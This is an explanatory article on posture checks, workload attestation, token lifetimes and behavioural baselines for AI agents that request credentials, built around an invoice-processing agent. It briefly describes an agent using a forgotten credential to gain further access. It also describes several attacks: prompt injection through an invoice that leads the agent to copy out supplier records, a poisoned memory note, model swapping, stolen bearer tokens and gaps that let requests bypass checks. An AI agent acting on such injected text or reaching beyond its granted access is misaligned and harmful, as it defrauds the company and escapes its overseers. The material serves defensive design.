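# Posture checks and behavioural baselines for AI agents that request credentials

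## What happens when an AI agent asks for a credential

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or filling in a form in another program. Most of those tools require a credential, which is a token, key or certificate that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The credential issuer is the service that decides whether to give the agent a credential and sets its scope (the actions and data it covers) and lifetime (how long it stays valid).

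Before issuing a credential, an organisation can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on. While the agent works, the organisation can demand a reason for each further permission, compare the agent's actions with a record of its normal behaviour, and withdraw the credential if the actions depart from that record. Security teams used versions of these controls on laptops and servers long before language models arrived. The controls are harder to apply to agents, mostly because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

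### Users, service accounts and agents

Companies have long issued credentials to people and to programs. A person logs in, perhaps with a phone as a second factor, and is responsible for what they do with that access. A conventional program gets a service account. For example, a nightly job might copy sales figures from one database to another. A developer wrote every step and the job does the same thing each night, so an administrator can read the code, see which two databases it uses and grant access only to those.

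An agent's developer writes the instructions and supplies the tools, but the model picks the steps at run time. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an agent takes in instructions, fetches further context from other resources, processes the results and may then act. It can repeat this loop many times in one task. Some of the fetched context is text that the developer never saw and that a stranger may have written. In a prompt injection attack, the stranger hides instructions in that text and the model follows them. In the draft, NIST asks industry how to set least privilege, the smallest set of permissions a job needs, for software whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An administrator can work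 out which permissions the nightly job needs by reading its code, but an agent's code doesn't show which steps the model will pick.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe further differences. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave. Anyone with the model's weights can run many copies at once. By default, an agent may also keep no memory between sessions, which leaves little on which to base a lasting identity. They conclude that engineers cannot adapt identity systems built for humans to agents and must design new ones from first principles.

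NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, treats most of the problems with agents' access as old mistakes repeated. When people lend agents their logins, or developers run agents on their own machines under their own accounts, nobody can tell from the logs which actions were the person's and which were the agent's. Others give agents long-lived API keys, which don't prove identity because anyone who copies a key from a configuration file can use it. Administrators grant broad roles, and an agent with a loosely worded goal may then try several ways to reach it, some through data that nobody expected it to touch. It may also find a forgotten credential and use it to gain further access. Asking a human to approve everything is a poor remedy, since people who see too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to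 have its own identifier and short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. They think existing standards already provide most of what this requires.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Otsuka and colleagues rate the existing standards for workload identity (an identity for a running program) as ready for use. The failures they list are mainly in chains of agents that delegate to other agents, in work that crosses company boundaries, and in judging what an agent intends. A single agent inside a single company avoids the first two problems but not the third, which no credential standard is meant to solve. Practice lags behind both positions. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

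### The invoice agent

For example, a manufacturing company might run an agent of that simple kind in its accounts department. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and queues the result for a member of staff to approve payment.

The company packages the agent as an image, the file from which a container or virtual machine starts. The image contains the agent's program, software libraries, standing instructions and tool definitions. An outside provider hosts the language model, and the program calls it over the network. The container runs on a host in the company's cloud account. The host runs endpoint protection, which is security software that records activity and can block it or isolate the host.

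On an ordinary day, the agent needs four permissions: to read the invoice mailbox, read purchase orders, read supplier records, and write match results to the queue. It also has a tool for changing a supplier's record but no standing permission to use it. It occasionally needs that permission when a supplier moves offices or changes banks. The company withholds it by default because whoever changes the bank details on a supplier's record decides where the next payment goes. The evidence for a change usually comes from outside the company, in an email or an invoice.

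### A decision for each request

Older corporate networks gave broad access to any user or program that got inside. Zero trust drops the assumption that whatever is inside the network can be trusted. *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's reference work on the subject (Special Publication 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), defines it as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions for each request, on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. A request from a server in the company's own data centre gets the same scrutiny as one from a hotel lobby.

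Their design divides the work between a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. In the decision point, a policy engine grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator carries out the decision by generating the session token and instructing the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The enforcement point stands in front of the resource, here the accounts system, and lets through only what the decision point has allowed. Some products merge the engine and the administrator into one service, and for the invoice agent that service is the credential issuer.

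The policy engine described by Rose and colleagues uses the request itself, the record of who or what is asking and with which privileges, the known state of the machine (software versions, patches, integrity), the resource's own requirements, and reports of current threats. It can also use previously observed behaviour. The 2020 design therefore already allowed for both posture and behaviour checks, and its "subjects" include applications as well as people. Rose and colleagues also describe an early version of the prompt injection problem, in which an attacker who can interact with a software agent that helps administer security might trick it into a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform.

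NIST has since begun to adapt the approach to agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter. What an agent may do should also be kept separate from what it decides to try, and access decisions should be deterministic. For the invoice agent, this means keeping the language model out of the policy engine. If a model read the same poisoned invoice and then ruled on the request, the hidden text could corrupt both the request and the ruling. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and plans a practice guide with worked implementations.

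### One request from start to expiry

When the host starts the invoice agent, the new process holds no password, because a secret packed into the image would be in every copy. The agent instead relies on a workload identity, which is based on facts about how and where the program runs. SPIFFE, an open framework on NIST's list of candidate standards, defines these identities, and software that implements it issues them as short-lived certificates or signed tokens.

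The agent presents this identity to the credential issuer and names the access it wants. The issuer then gathers attestation, which is signed evidence about what software is running and where, and checks the current state of the host, including whether endpoint protection is on. The policy engine compares the request and this evidence with the company's rules. One rule might allow the approved image to hold the four usual permissions for fifteen minutes if it runs on a protected host in the company's cloud account. If everything matches, the issuer signs a token.

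The token lists its holder, the four permissions, the one system that should accept it, and an expiry time of 9:15. OAuth 2.0, the most common standard for tokens that carry permissions, allows all of these fields. A plain bearer token works for whoever presents it. The August post therefore also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a matching private key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

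Each time the agent calls the accounts system, the enforcement point checks the credential's signature, expiry time, intended recipient and scope. It allows a call to read a purchase order but rejects a call to change a supplier's bank details, because the scope does not include that action. The agent then has to ask the issuer for that one permission.

At 9:15 the token stops working. If the agent still has invoices to process, it requests another, and the issuer can repeat every check. A two-hour run takes eight tokens, so the issuer inspects the software and the host eight times instead of once. The short lifetime also limits the damage from a change the issuer has not noticed. If an attacker takes over the host at 9:01 and nobody intervenes, the token works for another fourteen minutes, whereas an API key with a year left could work for that whole year. Rose and colleagues accept some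 gap of this sort, since they allow the evaluation behind a transaction to have taken place "sometime recently", and not necessarily just before it.

Shorter token lifetimes narrow the gap, but they give the issuer more work and make its failures spread faster, since every agent stops as soon as its current token expires. Rose and colleagues warn that an operational error could halt a whole enterprise if it makes the policy engine or policy administrator unreachable.

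Four controls act at different points in this sequence:

| Control | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Posture check | Tests the state of the agent's software and host | Before the first token and at each renewal |
| Incremental privilege request | Makes the agent state a reason for one further permission | During the task, when the token's scope falls short |
| Behavioural baseline | Compares actions with a statistical description of the agent's normal activity | Throughout the run |
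| Revocation | Makes a credential unusable before it expires | At any time |

### Three questions with separate answers

These controls help establish whether the software is approved, whether its request is allowed, and whether it is behaving as usual. The first question has a fairly clear answer, because the software image either matches the approved one or does not. A written policy answers the second, but only as well as its writers anticipated the case. The third answer is only an estimate, based on the agent's past behaviour and how much variation the company will tolerate. A policy engine can weigh all three answers in one decision, but a yes to one is little evidence of a yes to the others.

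Suppose a thief steals a bearer token and uses it from another machine to read purchase orders at the agent's normal pace. The token's scope permits this, but the requests don't come from the approved software. An enforcement point that checks only the token has no basis for refusing them. Otsuka and colleagues point out the reverse problem, that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". The approved image, running on a healthy host, can read an invoice with hidden instructions and start copying out every supplier record. Because it has permission to read those records, only the unusual volume reveals the attack.

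A compromised agent is more dangerous when it has excessive permissions. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech reports on security guidance in which such agents approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. For example, an invoice agent with standing permission to change bank details could make one fraudulent change. Because the change would come from the right software with a valid token, it would be easy to miss among several hundred other actions that day.

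The checks can also give different results when nothing is wrong. For example, a supplier really changes banks, the agent asks for the extra permission, a member of staff confirms the new account by telephone, and the issuer grants the permission. The agent is running the approved image, and the action is within its scope. But if the agent last changed a supplier's record six months ago, a baseline built on recent activity may well flag the change.

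## Checking the software image before a credential is issued

The credential issuer checks the agent's software by comparing two numbers. Getting the right number from a machine that an attacker may control is harder, and the comparison doesn't cover some important parts of an AI agent.

### Digests, signatures and allowlists

A cryptographic digest is a fixed-length number that a hash function calculates from a file. SHA-256, the usual function for container images, produces a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing a single character in the invoice agent's standing instructions gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A container image has several layers of files, so the build software records each layer's digest in a manifest and then calculates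 the manifest's digest, which covers every file in the image. A label such as "invoice-agent, version 1.4" doesn't guarantee what the image contains, because a developer can later attach the same label to a different image.

A digest identifies an image, but it takes a digital signature to show that someone approved it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a workflow in which the company's build pipeline signs each version of an agent, and the software that deploys the agent then requests an identity that refers to the signed version. The paper comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS. The pipeline computes the signature from the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this image.

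A signature stays valid even if the company no longer trusts the image it signed, so the company also keeps an allowlist of the digests it currently accepts. If version 1.4 of the invoice agent has a flaw in the library that opens PDF files, the company deletes 1.4's digest from the allowlist.

The company can consult this list at two moments. When the container starts, the host's orchestration software checks the downloaded image's digest and signature and will not start an image that is not on the list. When the agent later requests a credential, the issuer compares the running container's digest with the current list. If the company deletes version 1.4 from the list at 9:05, the invoice agent's current token works until 9:15, but the issuer will not renew it. With only the start-up check, the flawed version could keep working until somebody restarted the container, perhaps weeks later.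 The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to go further and validate an agent's identity and claims every time it performs a critical operation.

The check at renewal normally doesn't detect an attacker who has broken into the running process and altered it, because the host reports which image the container started from and doesn't recalculate the digest from what is in memory. Endpoint protection is needed to detect that kind of intrusion.

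### How SPIRE issues an identity

The issuer also can't accept the digest from the agent itself, because any program can send the right value. Something outside the agent has to inspect it. SPIRE, the reference implementation of the SPIFFE framework, checks the host first and then the process.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central SPIRE server, which signs identity documents, and a SPIRE agent on every host. The SPIRE agent is a conventional background program with no language model in it. Before either can identify the invoice agent, an administrator writes a registration entry. This maps an identity, such as "accounts/invoice-agent", to a set of selectors, which are properties that a process must have to receive that identity. The sequence then runs as follows:

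1. The SPIRE agent starts on the host and collects proof of which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, this is typically an identity document that the platform supplies to the machine. Elsewhere it might be a private key in a security chip, or a join token that works only once.
2. The SPIRE server checks the document with Amazon and can ask for further facts, such as the machine's tags. It then issues the SPIRE agent an identity document of its own.
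3. The server sends the SPIRE agent only those registration entries that apply to this host. The SPIRE agent requests an identity document for each and keeps the signed documents ready.
4. The invoice agent starts and requests its identity through a local socket.
5. The SPIRE agent gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel. It uses this to look up the process's properties, including the user ID it runs under, and queries the orchestration software for its service account and image digest.
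6. The SPIRE agent compares these properties with the selectors. If they match an entry, it hands over the corresponding document.

This short-lived document is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID). On Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software, every node that runs a workload needs its own SPIRE agent, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*. The SPIRE server can confirm a node's identity by submitting the node's service account token to Kubernetes for review.

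SPIRE checks the image only if the administrator configures it to. SPIFFE's example selectors mostly describe how a process runs: its user ID, group ID, file path, service account or namespace. Otsuka and colleagues add the container image digest to the list. If the registration entry for the invoice agent lists only a user ID and a service account, any image running under that account receives the invoice agent's identity. If the entry also lists the digest, a modified image receives no identity, but the administrator has to update the entry with every release. Companies that release several times a day may be tempted to leave the digest out and rely on the start-up check.

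The SPIRE server helps check the host, but only the local SPIRE agent inspects the process. An attacker who controls the host's kernel can therefore give the SPIRE agent false information about a process and collect any identity document the agent holds. Step 3 limits the damage, since the SPIRE agent on an accounts host has no document for the payroll system unless payroll software also runs there.

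The invoice agent can now present its SVID to the credential issuer and request a token that carries permissions. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets store, accepts an SVID directly in exchange for a Vault token. They also report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE together with OAuth in production.

### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

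SPIRE is one of several attestation systems, and engineers have a common vocabulary for comparing them. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set it out as RFC 9334, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. They define three main roles:

- The attester produces evidence about itself, such as a signed statement of which image is running.
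- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, for instance a list of known-good digests, and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party applies its own policy to that result and makes the decision, such as whether to grant a token.

For the invoice agent, the host is the attester and the credential issuer is the relying party. SPIRE splits the verifier's work between the server, which checks the host, and the local SPIRE agent, which checks the process. Birkholz and colleagues allow one component to fill several roles, but with a separate verifier, only the verifier has to handle different chip makers' evidence formats, and the issuer can work with a single format for results.

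The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows it to any relying party that asks. An SVID works roughly like this. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft on combining attestation with secure connections, recommends the background check where freshness matters most, and the passport for performance, scale, and cases where the relying party cannot reach the verifier. A company could use both for the invoice agent. A passport would be enough to renew the four everyday permissions every fifteen minutes, and an outage at the verifier would not immediately stop the invoices. Changes to a supplier's bank details are only occasional, so the issuer could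 wait for a new background check each time.

Both models need protection against old evidence. A signed statement that the host was healthy last Tuesday still has a valid signature, so an attacker who recorded it could send it again. One defence is a nonce, a random number that the verifier generates for a single request. The attester has to include the nonce in the evidence before signing, so evidence from last Tuesday can't contain it. The other defence is a timestamp that states when the attester produced the evidence. The verifier rejects anything older than, say, five minutes. With a timestamp, the verifier doesn't have to send a message first, but both sides need clocks that an attacker can't change.

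A nonce shows that the attester signed the evidence recently, but the measurement inside may be older. For example, the host may have measured the image when the container started in June, then signed that measurement together with today's nonce. A careful policy therefore also sets a maximum age for the measurement. In the passport model, the relying party also has to check the age of the attestation result, usually through an expiry time.

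### What hardware adds

A verifier often judges an application on the assumption that the software underneath it reported accurate information. Birkholz and colleagues explain that assurance is stronger when hardware, or code in read-only memory, vouches for that information. Their example is a chain of measurements made as a machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then measure an application. Because the kernel is measured before it runs, a modified kernel cannot hide the modification. The manufacturer vouches for the code in read-only memory, which no other software measures.

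A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, can store and sign these measurements. A trusted execution environment also isolates the running program. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as an area of the processor that protects code and data from the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines and even the machine's owner. This protection matters most to companies that rent their hosts, because they would otherwise have to trust the cloud provider's administrators.

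The Coalition for Secure AI describes a process in which the agent's code runs in the trusted execution environment, which generates a key pair internally and produces a signed quote that ties the public key to a measurement of the code. An attestation service validates the quote and issues a short-lived SVID or token. As with proof-of-possession tokens, a copied credential is useless without the private key. A modified agent has a different measurement, so it fails validation. Hardware attestation relies on the manufacturer's design and keys, and an attacker with physical possession of the machine may be able to defeat it.

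### A signed manifest for code and model

An image check treats an AI agent like any other program. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes checking the model too. It lists model swapping as a threat, in which an attacker replaces the approved model file while the agent keeps its credentials and continues to work. The agent could then behave very differently even though its code is still the approved code.

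The proposal requires agents whose tasks demand higher assurance to have a signed manifest with the hash of their code, its version and the identity of the signer. A check at run time must confirm that the loaded code matches the manifest. A company's policy may also require a signed manifest for the model, with its identifier, version and provider. An attestation engine compares the loaded model with this manifest and, if they match, adds proof of the match to the agent's identity as a further claim that access policies can use. If the manifest or the proof is missing, or the comparison fails, the system immediately blocks the agent from high-impact actions and raises a revocation event.

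The coalition gives its own example of an invoice-processing agent, which can also make small payments automatically. The agent's payment rules combine the current attestation state with limits on the amount and a list of approved suppliers. A failed check would at least block the accounts department's invoice agent from changing any supplier's record.

The coalition's document is guidance and includes no trial of the mechanism. Its wording also makes the model manifest optional. The check is much stronger for a company that keeps the model file on its own machines, because it can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the manifest. The company in the example gets its model from an outside provider and never sees the file, so it can compare only the name and version that the provider's service reports.

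### What a matching digest leaves out

The same difficulty affects everything that reaches the agent from outside its image. For the invoice agent, the division looks like this:

| Part of the agent | Location | Covered by the image digest |
|---|---|---|
| Program and software libraries | Image | Yes |
| Standing instructions and packaged tool definitions | Image | Yes |
| Language model | Provider's servers | No |
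| Full prompt for each invoice, including the email's text | Memory, at run time | No |
| Notes on past suppliers, if the agent keeps any | Database | No |
| Tools that the agent loads after it starts | Remote server | No |

The digest covers the standing instructions only because the company packages them in the image. If the company moves them to a settings page so that the accounts staff can edit them without a new release, the digest will no longer cover them, and somebody could rewrite them without changing the image.

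Stored memory can carry an attack from one run to the next. For example, a malicious email might lead the agent to save a note that a certain supplier's invoices need no purchase order. Even if the company restarts the agent from a clean, approved image every morning, the agent will read the note again. Tools that the agent loads from a remote server raise a similar problem, since the server's operator can change what a tool does or the description that the model reads before choosing it.

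The company can easily narrow some of these gaps by calculating digests for instructions and tool descriptions wherever it stores them, and adding those digests to the manifest. Memory and prompts change with every invoice, so there is no approved value to compare them with.

Otsuka and colleagues describe two research proposals for checking the model. One puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. The other, SVIP, converts the model's internal states during a run into a signal that outsiders can check, as evidence that a particular model produced a particular output. Both need the cooperation of whoever holds the model, and neither would protect the approved model from prompt injection.

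### Composition drift

Many of the parts outside the image change legitimately, with each change approved separately. In *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, Campbell (2026) uses the term "composition drift" for when an agent's tools, permissions, data sources, policies, infrastructure and links to other agents depart from the terms of its approval. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It contains a formal model and two worked scenarios, but no experiment.

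Campbell starts with two sets. B(t) contains the components that the company has approved by time t, listed in a manifest that the company signs again after every approved change. E(t) contains the components that the agent is really using. The difference between them is

D(t) = E(t) △ B(t),

which contains every component that is in one set but not in the other. If the invoice agent uses a currency-conversion tool that nobody approved, the tool appears in D(t). When D(t) is empty, the agent is running with exactly the components that the company approved.

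Campbell is mainly concerned that an agent can become dangerous while D(t) is empty. In the first scenario, an agent has permission to analyse one dataset. The company later allows it to create temporary stores for that data, then to read a second, sensitive dataset, and finally to hand work to a child agent that inherits its permissions. Each change is reasonable and passes review. Together, however, they let the agent copy the sensitive data into a store, keep the store indefinitely and give the child agent permanent access to it, even though nobody approved this.

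In the notation of the paper, P(t) is the company's policy, including limits on the purpose, duration and delegation of access. Every approved change grants something that is within the policy at the time. The trouble begins when

reach(B(t)) ⊄ P(t),

meaning that the approved components can jointly reach something that the policy forbids. Other controls, such as a network restriction, may still block it in practice, and Campbell counts a failure as realised only if the forbidden capability survives them. The second scenario is a control case. The same agent gains another summarising tool, a higher rate limit and a formatting tool, and the model flags nothing because the additions give it no new reach.

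An image check would miss the dangerous sequence, because permissions and data sources are outside the image, so its digest would stay the same throughout. Campbell's test is harder to apply than it seems, because the company has to write its policy precisely enough for a program to evaluate and calculate what a set of components can do in combination. Campbell also concedes that a comparison with a manifest can't find capabilities that arise only at run time and leave no record. Security teams already have tools that search a set of permissions for dangerous combinations. Since the test depends only on the current components and policy, running such a tool after every approval would probably provide much of the same benefit.

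### When the provider updates the model

Suppose the invoice agent's provider updates the language model overnight and the company changes nothing. In the morning the host starts the same image, whose digest is on the allowlist. The SPIRE agent finds the right user ID, service account and digest, and hands over the SVID. The credential issuer grants the usual four permissions.

The new model may still handle invoices differently. If the name on an invoice differs slightly from the name on the purchase order, the old model might have left the pair for staff to check, while the new one might treat it as a match. The new model might also ask more often for permission to change supplier records. Either change could affect which invoices the company pays.

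Campbell's tests might miss a model update. The paper's six kinds of component do not include the model, so a manifest that follows the list exactly would leave D(t) empty. The test of joint reach would not detect the update either, because the agent has the same tools and permissions and can reach exactly the same records. The update changes how the agent is likely to use them. Campbell distinguishes between what an agent is doing and what its components allow it to reach, and a model update affects the first. It can also make a behavioural baseline that the company built with the old model less reliable.

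The Coalition for Secure AI suggests adding the model's version to the manifest. This helps if the provider reports a new version, because the mismatch then stops high-impact actions until the company has approved the update. Before approving it, the company could run the new model on a few hundred old invoices and compare the results with its staff's original decisions. If the provider changes the model without changing the name or version, the manifest still matches. A company can reduce this risk by choosing a provider that offers fixed, dated versions, or avoid it by running the model on its own hosts, which costs more.

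### Agents and models outside the company

South (2025) raises a broader objection in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. SPIFFE and SPIRE work because an organisation knows and controls the machines that run its software, but agents often deal with other organisations, which cannot see those machines. South accepts that existing methods work well inside one company, as with the invoice agent's calls to the accounts system.

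This check is difficult when a supplier's agent asks the same accounts system for an invoice's payment date. The company can't install a SPIRE agent on the supplier's host and has no list of the images the supplier has approved.

South discusses several possible answers. An agent's token could state its model, provider and version, so that the receiving system can judge the risk. Organisations could federate their identity systems, meaning each accepts identities the other has signed. An agent could also have a portable identifier and manage its own keys, without depending on any one company's infrastructure. On the open web, an agent could sign its requests using Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, so that a site can tell which platform operates the agent.

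These methods establish who is vouching for an agent, so the company knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. They don't give the company its own evidence of what the supplier is running. A token that names an approved model is only as reliable as the supplier that signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends cautious defaults for unknown agents, such as read-only access, and short-lived credentials that the company can verify. These precautions are probably enough for a question about a payment date.

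Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence because it comes from the processor, not from the supplier's administrators. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which lets trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD verify each other across different clouds. But a valid measurement is useful only to a company that knows which software it represents. The supplier would have to publish the expected measurement for each release, or both companies would have to rely on a third party that had examined the software.

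The image check doesn't cover the invoice agent's model, which the provider runs. If the provider ran the model in a trusted execution environment and published a measurement for each version, the credential issuer could check the model before renewing a token, much as it checks the image. Otherwise the company has to rely on its contract and the version number the provider reports.

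## Checking endpoint protection and the state of the host

The image check misses changes to a program that is already running, so the credential issuer also needs evidence about the host, most of which comes from endpoint protection. A program called a sensor watches the host's processes, files and network connections and reports to a management service, which the protection vendor usually runs. The issuer rarely contacts the sensor directly and instead looks up the host's latest status in the management service.

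### What the issuer can ask about a host

| Signal | What a bad result can mean |
|---|---|
| Sensor installed | Somebody set up the host outside the company's normal process |
| Sensor running | The sensor crashed, or somebody stopped it |
| Sensor reporting | The host is off, the network has a fault, or somebody is blocking the sensor's traffic |
| Protection policy version | The sensor is working from old rules |
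| Patch level | The host still has flaws that attackers know about |
| Disk encryption | A thief who takes the disk can read it |
| Open alerts | The sensor found a threat and nobody has dealt with it |

The company has to decide which results are bad enough to refuse a credential. Sophos, a security vendor, publishes the rules its phone app uses to report a phone's status to Microsoft's device management service, Intune. A phone is non-compliant if the app has never run a scan or has been out of contact for too long. A clean scan makes it compliant. If the app finds malicious software, the customer's policy determines whether the phone is compliant.

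If the issuer refused any host that lacked a patch, the invoice agent would stop working whenever a vendor released one, so a company might allow a week for ordinary patches and a day for urgent ones. Disk encryption protects the data on a lost laptop, but it does little against an attacker already inside a running host, because the operating system decrypts files as programs read them.

### From the sensor to the decision

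In Microsoft's products, the signal passes through four stages:

1. The sensor reports what it finds to the protection vendor's service, which rates the risk to the device as low, medium or high.
2. The vendor's service sends this rating to Intune through a connector.
3. Intune compares the rating with the highest level the company accepts, checks settings such as disk encryption, and marks the device compliant or non-compliant.
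4. When a program on the device requests a token, Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, consults its policy engine, Conditional Access. If a policy requires a compliant device, Entra ID issues the token only to a device with that mark.

In Microsoft's example, a phone joins a network where an attacker could intercept its traffic. The phone loses access to the resources the user's company has chosen to protect until someone fixes the problem.

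Every stage can fail. In *Intune Compliance Policy*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, an administrator described devices that looked healthy on the protection service's dashboard while Intune listed their protection as deactivated and treated them as non-compliant. The connector between the two services reported no fault. Mirochnitchenko (2021) reported the opposite problem in *M365 Defender Medium risk does not honor Compliance rule in Intune*. A device at medium risk stayed compliant for a whole day, although the policy required low risk. A member of Microsoft's external staff suggested that the risk score had not synchronised. These are only two administrators' accounts, but they show that an issuer can get the wrong answer even when the sensor is working correctly.

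### Microsoft's rules for agents

Microsoft acknowledges that agents usually lack the signals that come with a person's sign-in, such as a second factor, a location or the state of a managed device. Conditional Access can check different things depending on whose identity the token carries, and Microsoft describes three arrangements:

- **On behalf of a user.** The token represents the person who signed in, so that person's policies apply, including any that require a compliant device. The evidence may describe the person's laptop while the agent runs on a server somewhere else.
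- **With the agent's own identity.** Under Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, the only condition available is agent risk, an estimate of how likely it is that someone has compromised the agent. The only control is to block access.
- **With the agent's own user account.** Some agents have an account with a mailbox and group memberships, like an employee's. A policy can require these agents to run on a compliant device.

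The device requirement is recent. Microsoft's earlier guide, *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents*, ruled out device compliance for all agents because they have no interactive sessions. In June, Microsoft (2026) made Windows 365 for Agents generally available. It gives an agent a managed Windows desktop in the cloud, called a Cloud PC, and lets administrators block agents whose Cloud PC is non-compliant. Microsoft still supports the Intune enrolment needed for this check only on Cloud PCs.

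An agent that runs directly in Microsoft's cloud has no device to check, so a compliance rule would block it and nobody could fix the problem. Microsoft therefore offers a further condition that limits the rule to sessions that start on an endpoint, such as a Cloud PC. This exempts cloud agents from the check, so the company needs a separate policy for them. If the company has no Conditional Access policy for agents, Entra ID allows every token request they make. A policy for "all users" doesn't cover agents' user accounts.

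The invoice agent runs in a container and uses its own identity. Conditional Access can block the agent if its risk level is high, but it cannot require the host to have a working sensor. The company could move the agent to a Cloud PC and give it a user account. That suits an agent that clicks through desktop programs, but it is wasteful for one that only calls a few interfaces.

The company could also build its own link between the host's sensor and Entra ID. Administrators can label agents with custom attributes, such as an approval status, and block any agent without the right label. A small program could remove the invoice agent's label when its host's sensor stops reporting, and Entra ID would then refuse the agent's next token request. The company would have to protect this program, since anyone who could edit the labels could get around the check. It would also have to stop the accounts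 system from accepting API keys, because requests that use them never pass through Entra ID.

### Laptops, containers and outside services

The available evidence depends on who controls the machine:

| | Managed laptop | Container on the company's cloud host | Third-party service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor status and alerts | Available | Available for the host | Only if the provider shares them |
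| Patch level | Available | Separate for the host and the image | Provider's statement |
| Disk encryption | Available | Cloud account's settings | Provider's statement |
| Possible replacements | Rarely needed | Host attestation, image scans, configuration records | Contract, independent audits, narrower access |

A managed laptop provides the most evidence, but that evidence covers the whole device. If an employee runs an unapproved agent under their own login on a compliant laptop, the laptop still passes. The issuer should also ignore the operating system that a device reports. Microsoft warns that Conditional Access identifies the operating system from text the device sends, which anyone can modify.

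A container has no device record of its own. If the company manages the host, it can install a sensor there that also watches the processes inside the containers. The issuer then has to match the agent to its host. SPIRE's check of the machine could link the two, and the issuer could use the machine's identity to look up its sensor. If the cloud provider manages the hosts, the company usually can't install a sensor on them and has to rely on image checks, the provider's security reports and whatever monitoring it can put inside the container.

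Conditional Access doesn't fill the gap for conventional programs either. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* notes that policies for these programs can only block access and cannot directly target managed identities, the accounts that Azure creates and manages for programs in its cloud. It calls this a significant gap. The policies also don't cover third-party cloud applications.

When another company hosts the agent, the customer can't install anything on the machine. It can ask for an independent audit, but an audit done months ago is weak evidence that a sensor is running now. Limiting what the agent can do is a better substitute for checking the host. For example, if a third party ran the invoice agent, the customer could forward individual invoices to it instead of giving it access to the whole mailbox. The customer could also put its own gateway in front of the accounts system and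 log every call there.

### How old the evidence can be

Suppose the management service refreshes each host's status every 15 minutes and a token lasts 60 minutes. The service records a healthy sensor at 9:00, and the issuer accepts that status when the agent requests a token just before 9:15. The token works until almost 10:15, when the status is almost 75 minutes old. If an attacker stopped the sensor at 9:01, the agent would still receive the token and could use it until about 74 minutes after the sensor stopped.

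If R is the time between refreshes, D the delay before a new status reaches the issuer and L the lifetime of the token, then

maximum age = R + D + L.

The 75-minute maximum assumes that compliance changes are passed on without delay. Relution's *Help with Conditional Access*, a guide from a device management vendor, reports that this usually takes one or two minutes, but that Microsoft sometimes caches the old value for up to an hour. A 60-minute delay would raise the maximum to 135 minutes. With no delay and requests at random times, the evidence is on average 7.5 minutes old when the issuer uses it and 37.5 minutes old halfway through the token's life.

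Shorter tokens reduce L, and pushed status changes replace R and D with the time that a message takes to arrive. If a message takes one minute, the results are:

| How status travels | Token lifetime | Longest use after the host's state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh every 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Refresh every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Refresh every 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
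| Push to the issuer | 60 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Push to the issuer | 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Push to the issuer and the enforcement point | 60 minutes | 1 minute |

Cutting the invoice agent's tokens from 15 minutes to 5 shortens the time an unhealthy host can keep using one by only 10 minutes, and it triples the number of requests from 32 to 96 in an eight-hour day. The issuer could also grant three tokens in a row based on the same status report. Pushing a warning to the issuer does little when tokens are long-lived, because the issuer can only refuse the next one. Sending the warning to the enforcement point as well helps much more, because the enforcement point can reject calls that use the current token. Pushed warnings need a regular signal that the connection still works, since a lost warning otherwise looks the same as a healthy host.

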